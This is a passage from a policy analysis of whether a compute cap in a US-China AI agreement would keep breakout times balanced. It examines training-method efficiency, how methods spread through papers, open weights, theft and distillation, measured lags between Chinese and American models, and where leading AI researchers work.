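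Other know-how has no efficiency figure. Patel and Han think that research on model design mainly made larger amounts of compute usable, by keeping training stable and fitting models into memory as they grew. Without that knowledge, a state might be unable to finish a 10^27 FLOP run, however long it had. A multiplier of 2 or 3 in the breakout formula cannot express this, because the knowledge determines whether the run works at all.

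### Would a cap slow the search for new methods?

A chip cap also limits the experiments that produce new methods. The main evidence that this would matter little is *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI. Barnett listed 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used for experiments in the papers that introduced them. The Transformer paper needed about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine whose eight chips together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100. A quarter of the innovations took almost no FLOP, because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently and can be checked without a full training run. Some of those still required many chips at once, such as a technique for spreading a model's training data and state over a cluster, which used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

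Excluding innovations that took almost no compute, the total FLOP behind a typical innovation has been growing by about 2.5x a year, and the capacity of the hardware used by about 2.1x a year. If hardware needs keep growing at that rate, Barnett projects, the median innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s, or 1% of the 100,000-chip cap in the example. Even then, such a cap would limit how many experiments a state could run at once, but it wouldn't rule out the typical one. Ruling that out would take a far lower cap, which could be hard to enforce. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, says he knows of no way to find every cluster of eight H100s in the world.

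Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, later work that confirmed a method at larger scale, and unpublished work at closed laboratories. They also come from researchers who had plenty of compute and might have got the same results with less if compute had been scarce.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the opposite assumption, that compute for experiments is what drives progress in methods. With A for the efficiency multiplier and X for experimental compute, their model is

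dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ

where β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as methods improve, and λ how much additional compute helps. After a while, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of X, so if compute grows half as fast, methods do too.

A cap holds X constant, and the equation then implies that A^β rises by a fixed amount each year, so A keeps growing but at a falling percentage rate. If β is 1 and methods are improving at 3x a year when the cap takes effect, a state that starts at A = 1 reaches 2.1 after one year, 3.2 after two and 6.5 after five. At a steady 3x a year, it would reach 243 after five years. With β at 0.5, where ideas get harder to find more slowly, it would reach 14 after five years under the cap. In this model the cap delays progress, though not by much at first. With β at 1, the state passes the 2.4 threshold after about 15 months, compared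 with just under ten at a steady 3x.

How much weight this deserves depends on whether the main constraint is compute or researchers. Compute and AI capabilities both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, which is consistent with the model but also with others. Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found that capability rises fairly steadily with training compute when methods stay the same. That result doesn't show where new methods come from. In an alternative version that includes researchers, methods improve faster whenever the research workforce grows, even if compute is flat, and AI systems that do research could enlarge that workforce. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how far compute limits frontier research.

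Finding out whether an idea works at full scale also takes resources. Industry researchers report that many ideas do well in small experiments and then scale poorly. Conversely, Gundlach and colleagues point out that a scale-dependent method may look modest, or even harmful, in a small test, so researchers who can run only small tests might discard it. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a memory-saving technique whose benefits were not apparent in 2019 because its first tests used models too small to run short of memory.

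Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could improve itself, has replied that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though there are fewer runs at frontier scale. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s.

Barnett's catalogue and the reports of failed scaling are compatible, because the first concerns the compute needed to develop a method and the second the compute needed to confirm that it works at scale. If the agreement imposed only a cap of 100,000 H100s, both states could run experiments of the size Josephson describes. If it also limited each training run to 10^24 FLOP, researchers would still come up with new methods, but nobody could lawfully test them at more than a thousandth of the size of a 10^27 FLOP breakout run. A violator who used these methods in a breakout run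 would risk having to restart partway through, and in the earlier example a restart gave the other side enough time to respond. Methods that a state had proved in large runs before signing would not carry that risk.

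## How fast do training methods cross borders?

A leader's proven methods give it a hidden advantage only until the follower learns them. Published ideas have often crossed borders within months, though developers have sometimes taken years to use them in their strongest models. In autumn 2026 the best Chinese models were probably about seven months behind the best American ones in test scores, but the lag in methods may be quite different.

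### Papers and open weights

A paper usually describes an idea in enough detail for a skilled reader to rebuild it, but it seldom includes the failed experiments, the full recipe for the training data, or the code that keeps a large cluster running.

Mixture-of-experts models show how much those omissions can matter. Google researchers published the modern form of the design in January 2017, and in January 2021 Google described a mixture-of-experts Transformer with 1.6 trillion parameters. Google's code depended on Google's own chips and software, so a team at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote a version for Nvidia chips and released it that March. By June the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had announced a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, more than four years after the original paper but only five months after Google's trillion-parameter model.

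Some developers took much longer to trust mixture-of-experts with their best models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, as an ordinary Transformer because it wanted a stable training run. It switched to mixture-of-experts with Llama 4 in April 2025, eight years after Google's paper. Meta could read that paper all along, so it probably lacked confidence that it could keep such a run stable.

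When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download the finished model, get its exact design and the results of all its training, and train it further. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, built its own coding model on a Chinese open-weight one, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. But the weights do not come with the training data or a record of failed runs, so a state could use such a model as a head start in a breakout without knowing how to make the model itself.

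DeepSeek has published many of its efficiency techniques, and some took about a year to appear in models abroad. In February 2024 it described GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses less computing power. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and the training program scores each answer against the group's average, which removes the need for a second network to predict the score. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle adopted GRPO for its Tülu models in February 2025, after DeepSeek had used it successfully to train R1. In December 2025, a year after DeepSeek-V3 came out, the French company Mistral released a model with nearly the same design. Companies that publish little may have used these techniques sooner.

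### People and stolen files

Researchers who change employers bring unwritten knowledge, such as which warning signs to look for during a large training run. Yao Shunyu, for example, left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent. But one person knows only part of a system that hundreds of people built, and cannot lawfully take the code or data. In The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*, Yao says China could realistically catch up in three to five years, and that the main technical hurdle is its lack of advanced chipmaking machines.

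Some experience also depends on particular hardware. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that DeepSeek delayed a model that year after failing to train it on Huawei chips. The company had already trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia chips. Two states with the same number of H100-equivalents could therefore get different results from the same method if they had to run it on different chips.

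Theft can transfer the code and internal documents that a departing researcher must leave behind. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Prosecutors said he had uploaded files for about a year, so a thief can collect a lot before anyone notices. The thief's employer would still need engineers who could adapt the software to other machines. Stealing a model's weights would bring the same benefits as an open-weight release, but from a model its developer had meant to keep closed.

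### Independent discovery

Developers also find methods for themselves, which is easier once someone else has shown that a method exists. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The company said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning and that scores rose with more training and more thinking time. But it did not publish the details of its training method, and it hid the models' full reasoning from users.

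DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks after o1-preview came out, and on 20 January 2025 it released R1 with its weights and a paper. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, described a similar method the same week. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model. R1 came four months after o1-preview, whereas open models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4.

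DeepSeek was well prepared because it had a strong base model, V3, and a reinforcement learning technique that it had published seven months before o1-preview. In one experiment, it gave V3 no worked examples and rewarded it only for correct answers in a required format. The share of mathematics competition problems that the model solved on its first attempt rose from 16% to 71%. Copying OpenAI's hidden reasoning would not easily explain that result, although V3's training data may have included some text written by American models.

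The four months also depended on a clue from OpenAI's announcement, from which every competitor learned that reinforcement learning was worth a serious attempt. A state that found a comparable method under a chip cap and saved it for a breakout would give no such clue.

### What distillation transfers

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to Chinese teams short of chips because they can reuse the result of one expensive query to a stronger model. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in Khaleej Times, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents. Reuters notes that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model but cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or eliminate the need for advanced computing power.

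For selected skills, training a model on a stronger model's outputs can work better than the reinforcement learning that produced those skills. In the R1 paper, DeepSeek trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. One copy learned from about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had curated with R1, and it solved 73% of a set of competition problems. The other went through large-scale reinforcement learning of its own and solved 47%. DeepSeek nevertheless concluded that moving beyond the existing frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

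A student model also doesn't pick up all of its teacher's behavior. CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained a model for financial reasoning on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. The teacher refused politically sensitive questions about China or gave whitewashed answers, but the student answered a question about Uyghur detention camps that the teacher had deflected, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. CTGT sells distilled models, so it has a commercial interest in that finding.

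The evidence suggests that distillation mainly transfers behaviour on the kinds of question the distiller asks. It doesn't reveal how the teacher model's developers designed the network, chose the data or kept the training run stable, which a state needs to know to build a successor.

The distinction is less clear when the copied behaviour is programming or experimental work, because developers can then use the student to help build the next model. They can also use the teacher directly. An employee of a Chinese company describes one such method in SBS News' *우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체*, which relays reporting by The Information. The team gives an American model and its own model the same question, has the American model review its own model's answer and suggest corrections, and then repeats the process.

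### The dispute over Chinese distillation

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It acknowledged that distillation is also a legitimate method, which American companies use to make cheaper versions of their own models. By September it had reported nearly 200 million suspect exchanges.

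On 8 September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, widened the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said it significantly shortened development. They also said that MiniMax had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for internal software work.

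China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation the next day as baseless. The ministry, as translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), calls distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. It also accuses Washington of a double standard, since American developers have disclosed distilling Chinese models. Chinese officials had taken a slightly softer line in private talks in July. According to a US official quoted by Reuters, they said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Moonshot has attributed the performance of its Kimi K3 model to original architectural changes.

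The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but three of them came out after that period: Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. Most of the others came out after the first releases of V3 and R1, so they could have contributed only to later versions. The broader accusation may still be right, but the list is poor evidence about how DeepSeek first built R1. Later allegations that DeepSeek and Moonshot copied OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also lack public proof. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026), nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data to support them.

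For a chip cap, the size of the benefit from distillation matters more than whether it broke anyone's terms of service. One source told The Information that people inside DeepSeek expected the company to fall nine months behind the best American models, up from between three and six, if American companies blocked distillation completely. That estimate implies that distillation shortens DeepSeek's lag by three to six months.

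American companies began enforcing their restrictions on distillation more aggressively in September, which might have shown how much those restrictions delay Chinese models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new defences cut the data distillers collected from Claude by around 90 to 99%. But some distillers reportedly moved to OpenAI's models, so the total data collected from American models probably fell by less. Z.AI then missed its November target for its next flagship model, partly because of such defences, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). New American limits on renting chips abroad took effect that same month, so later delays will be hard to attribute to either measure alone.

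### How far behind are Chinese models?

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) explains the usual method, which finds the earliest rival model that scored at least as well as a given model on a test and takes the time between their releases as the lag. Epoch AI applies this method to its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and reports lags for Chinese models and for open-weight models from any country. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains, including two benchmarks with questions that developers had not seen. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the lag on cyber tasks, but NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* presents that estimate as a general one.

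| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general index | 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general index | Since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, general index | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | May 2026 | 8 months |
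| yaroslavvb | Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and closed models, general index | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | Z.AI's GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber tasks | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The open-weight lag and the Chinese lag are different measures, because some open models come from American companies and some Chinese models are closed. Meta's Llama models, for example, were among the best open models in 2023 and 2024.

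Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how analysts measure the lag. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that because models come out at intervals, an analyst has to match each follower with a model slightly above it or slightly below it, or fit a smooth line. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months before it, scored 153.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released more than eight months before it, scored 150.0. A straight line between those two puts Kimi K2.6 just under seven months behind.

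The same choice affects Epoch's four-month figure for open-weight models. Epoch also gives that gap as 8 points, and in another analysis it finds the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points take about seven months. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of GPT-5 and of GPT-5.5, a model OpenAI released three days after Kimi K2.6.

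Public tests may also make the follower look closer to the leader than it is. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The authors warn that private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models perform worse than they should.

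A gap in benchmark scores does not convert directly into a time lag. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall at only 3% in October 2026, based on one benchmark where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that, on another index in late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65, a shortfall of 28%.

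The gap also varies by task. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in front-end coding when it came out in July 2026. But Kimi K3 did far worse than those models in government tests of cyberattack skills. One possible reason is that the public versions of American models have safeguards against cyberattack requests, so a developer training a model on their answers would collect few good ones.

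A reasonable central estimate of the lag for autumn 2026 is seven months, and anything from four to nine is plausible. If methods improved sixfold a year and explained the whole lag, seven months would give the United States a multiplier of 2.8, which is above the 2.4 that let the leader in the earlier example finish before the other side could respond.

### Why a lag in scores is not a lag in methods

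Chips explain some, and perhaps all, of the gap between American and Chinese models. In January 2026, Chinese executives said that American computing infrastructure was 10 to 100 times the size of China's. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5 and that OpenAI used about 11 times as much for GPT-5. GPT-5 came out nearly six months earlier and scored only 1.8 points higher. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, general progress over those months would explain a factor of about 2.3, well short of 11. Moonshot therefore appears to have trained more efficiently than OpenAI, even allowing for Kimi K2.5's slightly lower score.

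That comparison could easily mislead, because Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative and the count for Kimi K2.5 leaves out any teacher model's compute. Distillation raises a follower's scores without teaching it all the methods behind them, so it can make the lag in methods look smaller than it is. Limited access to chips can make the lag look larger. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, even though its researchers would know just as much as before.

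The choice of dates can shift the measured lag by months. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Counting from the announcement gives a lag four months longer than counting from the release, a difference as large as Epoch's whole open-weight lag for 2026. A company may also use a model internally before announcing it.

Nobody has measured the effects of chips and distillation well enough to say which state would be ahead in methods under an equal cap, or by how much.

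### Would diffusion slow under an agreement?

An agreement would probably close several routes. Each government would have reason to keep secret any methods that could shorten a breakout, and might stop its companies from publishing them or releasing strong open weights. Limits on travel and foreign employment would make it harder for researchers to share what they know. Companies could cut off foreign users, which would make distillation harder. Less sharing would hurt the United States too, since its developers use Chinese papers and open models.

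Gan's model gives a rough idea of what this could do to a follower that is trying to catch a paused leader. The follower's capability F_B grows according to

dF_B/dt = own research + δ × (F − F_B)

where F is the leader's capability and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, about 11% in Gan's main example. Diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress at first, but contributes less as the gap closes. A follower that starts six months behind catches up in 12 months. Setting δ to zero in the same equation, which closes every route except independent discovery, raises that to about 20 months.

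In that example, the follower's own research is only about an eighth as strong as the leader's. Under an equal chip cap, it could be much stronger. With the leader's compute and no diffusion, the equation gives the 4.4 months mentioned earlier, or about five if compute stays fixed. So in this model, equal chips help the follower more than access to the leader's methods does.

However, Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements, and the 81% follows from those assumptions. The equal-compute case also assumes that the follower's researchers make as much progress with a given amount of compute as the leader's did. If they are less skilled or experienced, catching up would take longer, and secrecy would matter more.

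Secrecy would also make the lag harder to measure. Every estimate in the table depends on models that outsiders can test. If both states stopped releasing their best models, neither could tell from public scores whether the other had caught up or pulled further ahead.

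## Where do leading AI researchers work, and what is a talent lead worth?

Even if every existing method spreads to both states, the one with better researchers can pull ahead again. At a leading AI conference in 2025, more authors worked in China than in the United States, a reversal since 2022. But most of these authors' work is not frontier training, and many people who do frontier training no longer publish.

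### Origin, training and place of work

When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, it named 11 researchers. Metz and Tan (2025) report in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* that all 11 were immigrants and seven came from China. Counted by workplace, however, the whole group is part of the US talent pool. Workplace matters more than origin for breakout time, because a government can use only the researchers it can reach, though origin gives some idea of who might leave.

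The longest-running count is MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) and its predecessor, which sampled researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a conference that accepts about a quarter of submissions. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* defines "origin" as the country of a researcher's first degree. The trackers record graduate school separately. They count researchers in the country where they work, even if their employer has its headquarters elsewhere, so someone at Tencent's American office counts as working in the United States.

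MacroPolo closed in 2025. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang continued its series with a much larger sample in *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in September 2026.

| NeurIPS year | Authors sampled | First degree from China | Working in China | Working in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 675 | 29% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022 | 867 | 47% | 27% | 46% |
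| 2025 | over 10,000 | 57% | 41% | 34% |

The 2022 sample had a margin of error of 7 points, and analysts report slightly different results from it. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) puts that year's shares at 42% for the United States and 28% for China. The American decline since 2022 is either 12 or 8 points, depending on which estimate is used, and the smaller figure is barely outside the margin. The decline since 2019 is too large for sampling error to explain.

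NeurIPS accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If the number of authors grew in proportion, the number working in the United States rose by about 60% even though the US share fell, and the number working in China more than tripled.

The Carnegie Endowment also reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures reflect moves made over whole careers rather than in 2025 alone, because they roughly match the difference between how many people in the sample took their first degree in each country and how many work there now.

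The United States still depends heavily on researchers from China. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites a finding that 38% of top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. The Carnegie Endowment says this share has since risen by 4 points, which would bring it to 42%, or about 14% of the whole 2025 sample. If all these researchers moved to China, China's share of the sample would rise to about 55% and the American share would fall to about 20%.

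Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had first degrees from China and were at American institutions at the time. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Even a few returning researchers can matter a great deal. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot in 2023.

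China's gain comes mostly from people who stay. The share of Chinese graduates in the NeurIPS samples who work in China rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu* reports a separate Economist analysis of more than 4,000 authors from the 2025 conference, which put the share who stayed in China to study and do research at 68%, up from 30% in 2019.

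### Why publications are a weak guide to frontier skill

A NeurIPS paper shows that its authors can do good research, but not that they can keep a training run stable on 50,000 chips. The conference covers theory and many other topics, and many authors are students. VnEconomy cites an estimate by the data company Digital Science that 47% of China's leading AI researchers are students, compared with 30% in Western countries. This is promising for China's research in ten years, but students are less likely to have run large training jobs.

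Companies train nearly all frontier models, but they have become less visible in the research literature. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index report* (2026) shows that industry's contributions to the year's 100 most-cited AI papers fell from 17 in 2021 to six in 2024, even though its share of notable new models grew. A laboratory that stops publishing drops out of conference counts even if its researchers are as skilled as before. American companies have kept more of their methods secret than Chinese ones, so the counts probably understate the American position at the frontier.

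Broader counts differ so much that they can't be measuring the same people. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports 52,000 AI researchers in China in 2024. The Mainstream's *India ranks second in global AI talent pool* cites Stanford's count of AI authors and inventors, which has 220,520 in the leading country and 50,460 in India. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites a Digital Science finding that China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined.

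A treaty would concern a smaller group. Scher thinks the researchers relevant to frontier development plausibly number in the thousands or tens of thousands worldwide. He considers groups ranging from technical staff at frontier companies (thousands) to all software engineers and AI chip company employees (tens of millions). NeurIPS had 25,677 authors in 2025, which is within his estimate, but the two groups may overlap only partly.

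Studying a company that has built strong models avoids some of these problems. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, examined the careers of 223 people named on DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 whose affiliations they found, 111 had only studied or worked at Chinese institutions, and 49 had been affiliated with an American institution, most of them for a single year. Their update, published by the Hoover Institution (2026), covers 356 people on seven papers and has a similar result: 145 of 271 had never been affiliated with an institution outside China. A state can evidently build a near-frontier team without sending most of its members abroad.

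These figures have weaknesses too. The 197 people listed on the DeepSeek-V3 paper include 30 who labelled data and 17 who worked in business or compliance. The career data come from OpenAlex, an automated catalogue of publications that may have mixed up the records of people with the same name. It lists some people from DeepSeek's papers at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka. If these are mistakes, fewer of DeepSeek's staff have American experience than the studies suggest.

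Citation counts don't identify frontier skill well either. Zegart and Johnston found a median of 338 citations among contributors to OpenAI's paper on the safety of o1, 249 among contributors to DeepSeek's five papers, and 501 among the 31 people who worked on all five. By that measure, DeepSeek's core team was stronger than OpenAI's typical contributor, although OpenAI had the first reasoning model.

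The size of the DeepSeek team may be more informative than its citations. The V3 paper lists 148 people in research and engineering. If the 2025 NeurIPS sample is representative, about 8,700 of the conference's authors worked in the United States and 10,500 in China. Each country has many times as many researchers as a team like DeepSeek's needs, so a difference of a few thousand is a poor guide to breakout time. People with experience of large training runs are probably much scarcer. The Hoover Institution's update again finds 31 people named on all of DeepSeek's papers, which suggests that the core team has stayed together, although a paper can list people who have since left.

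### Visas, exit bans and incentives to return

The US government has made it harder for some researchers to enter the country. It has long restricted visas for Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military-civil fusion strategy. In September 2025, Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled foreigners. Higher Ed Dive's *Trump’s $100K fee for H-1B visas struck down* reports that the government had received only 85 payments by mid-February 2026.

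A federal judge in Boston struck down the $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas in June 2026, contradicting an earlier ruling in Washington that had upheld it. According to Texas Public Radio's *Federal judge strikes down Trump's $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas* (2026), the fee was already due to expire that September.

The fee may have affected AI laboratories less than other employers. Mondaq's *H-1B Program Update* explains that it applied to people entering from abroad, not to those already in the country who switched from another visa, as foreign students finishing American doctorates usually do. A second change may even help the laboratories, because the annual H-1B lottery now gives four entries to applicants in the highest of four wage bands and one to those in the lowest, and senior AI researchers are highly paid.

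Even so, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States appears to have fallen 89% since 2017, including an 80% fall in the last year, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*. The country can still have a large research workforce because those already there tend to stay, but it will have fewer new people to replace those who retire or leave.

Beijing has focused on keeping AI talent in China. In 2025 officials told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. By May 2026, some at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. The authorities decide whom to restrict based on their importance to the country as well as their seniority. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass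 family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that by September the requirement also covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives.

New exit bans took effect in China on 15 September for people whom the government considers a danger to the country's "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Officials had become more worried about losing technology and staff after Meta agreed to pay $2 billion for Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. Beijing ordered Meta to undo the purchase and reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China.

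These limits could backfire if ambitious engineers emigrate before they become important enough to need permission. But China also gives people reasons to stay or return, including competitive salaries, research funding and help with housing, according to VnEconomy. It says the share of Chinese researchers returning from abroad rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. Ma says AI salaries in China are now fairly close to those in Silicon Valley, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026).

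The 2025 conference sample is too early to show the effects of most of these measures. Under a chip cap, barriers to movement would leave each state with the researchers it already had, so if one state were improving its methods faster than the other, it could keep doing so for longer.

### What faster research does to breakout time

Suppose two states begin a cap with the same methods and 100,000 H100-equivalents each. One makes its methods three times as efficient each year, and the other makes them ten times as efficient because it has better researchers. After two years, their methods are 9 and 100 times as efficient as at the start, so the second state leads by a factor of about 11 if no methods spread between them.

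A much smaller difference in research output can produce this gap. Because improvements multiply, the fair way to compare progress is by continuous growth rates, which are 1.1 a year for a threefold annual gain and 2.3 for a tenfold one. The better researchers therefore need to make only about 2.1 times as much progress each year.

In the earlier example, a state could finish a breakout before the other side responded once its multiplier passed 2.4. The faster state reaches that level in 4.6 months and the slower one in 9.6. During the five months in between, only the faster state could break out safely. After that both could, so a fixed cap would fail on both sides long before the gap reached 11.

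Lowering the cap would not remove the difference. If the parties cut it ninefold over the two years to offset the slower state's progress, the slower state would again need 289 days to break out, but the faster one would need only 26. To give the faster state a breakout time of 289 days, they would have to cut the cap 100-fold, and the slower state would then need almost nine years.

The gap is limited because methods spread between states. If the slower state learned each of the faster state's methods seven months late, it would never be more than seven months behind. With the faster state progressing 10x a year, that is a gap of 3.8x. The gap would reach that size after about 13 months and then stop growing.

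The difference in researcher numbers looks too small to produce anything like an 11-fold gap. China had 41% of the 2025 NeurIPS sample and the United States 34%, a ratio of 1.2. If research output were proportional to headcount, which is a generous assumption, and American methods improved threefold a year, Chinese methods would improve 3.8-fold a year and the gap after two years would be 1.6-fold. If output grew only with the square root of headcount, because researchers duplicate one another's work, the gap would be 1.2-fold. A much larger gap would need a difference in skill, which these counts can't measure.

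Skill also helps a state avoid wasted runs. In the earlier example, a restart halfway through lengthened the leader's run from 96 days to 145, too long to finish before a 120-day response. Suppose two teams had identical methods and chips, but the experienced team had a 10% chance of having to restart and the less experienced one had a 40% chance. Their chances of finishing in time would be 90% and 60%. A government deciding whether to cheat might care more about that difference than about a somewhat higher multiplier.

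### Does talent matter less when experiments are scarce?

Talented researchers can't do much with ideas they can't test, so if compute for experiments is what limits progress, a cap should make the difference between the two research teams less important. The model by Whitfill and colleagues described earlier gives an idea of how much less. In that model, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as methods improve, and a cap slows progress over time. The next table shows the gap between the same two states, assuming the better researchers always make 2.1 times as much progress from the same starting point.

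| How methods improve under the cap | Gap after 2 years | Gap after 5 years | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a steady 3x and 10x a year | 11 | 412 | No limit |
| Slowing, with β = 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Slowing, with β = 1 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

The 11-fold gap depends on both states maintaining their yearly rates of progress under the cap. If progress slows as the model predicts, the same difference in skill produces a gap of only 1.9- to 3.3-fold after five years.

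However, the table assumes that scarcity leaves the better team's relative advantage unchanged. Scarcity might increase it, because a team that can run only a few large experiments has to choose them well. Suppose there are 100 plausible ideas, and ten of them would work, each raising efficiency by 25%. An inexperienced team picks ideas at random, so one test in ten succeeds. An experienced team can tell more from small experiments, so half of its large tests succeed until it has found all ten.

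Talent helps most when tests are scarce enough that a team has to choose which ideas to try, but not so scarce that even a good team finds little. If each team can run 100 large tests, both find every good idea and experience gives no advantage. If each can run 20, the experienced team finds all ten good ideas and the other finds two on average, which puts them about sixfold apart. If each can run four, they find 2 and 0.4 on average, and the gap is only 1.4-fold.

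A moderate cap could therefore make a talent lead more valuable, while a very tight one would make it less valuable. Barnett projected that the median new method in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s to develop. A state with 100,000 H100s could run about 100 such projects at once if it used its chips for nothing else, while a state with 1,000 could run only one. How selective either state would need to be depends on the number of plausible ideas, which nobody knows.

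DeepSeek is the best-known example of a skilled team doing well with few chips. It trained V3 with about a tenth of the GPU-hours that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. But many other Chinese teams also had trouble getting chips, and DeepSeek is famous because it did better than they did. Its success suggests that skill matters when chips are scarce, but not that it matters more than when they are plentiful.

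By contrast, Moonshot expects that losing its overseas chips would at least double the time between its major releases, which suggests that chip scarcity slows research. But some of that delay would come from slower final training runs rather than fewer experiments, so even this doesn't isolate the effect of scarcity on research.

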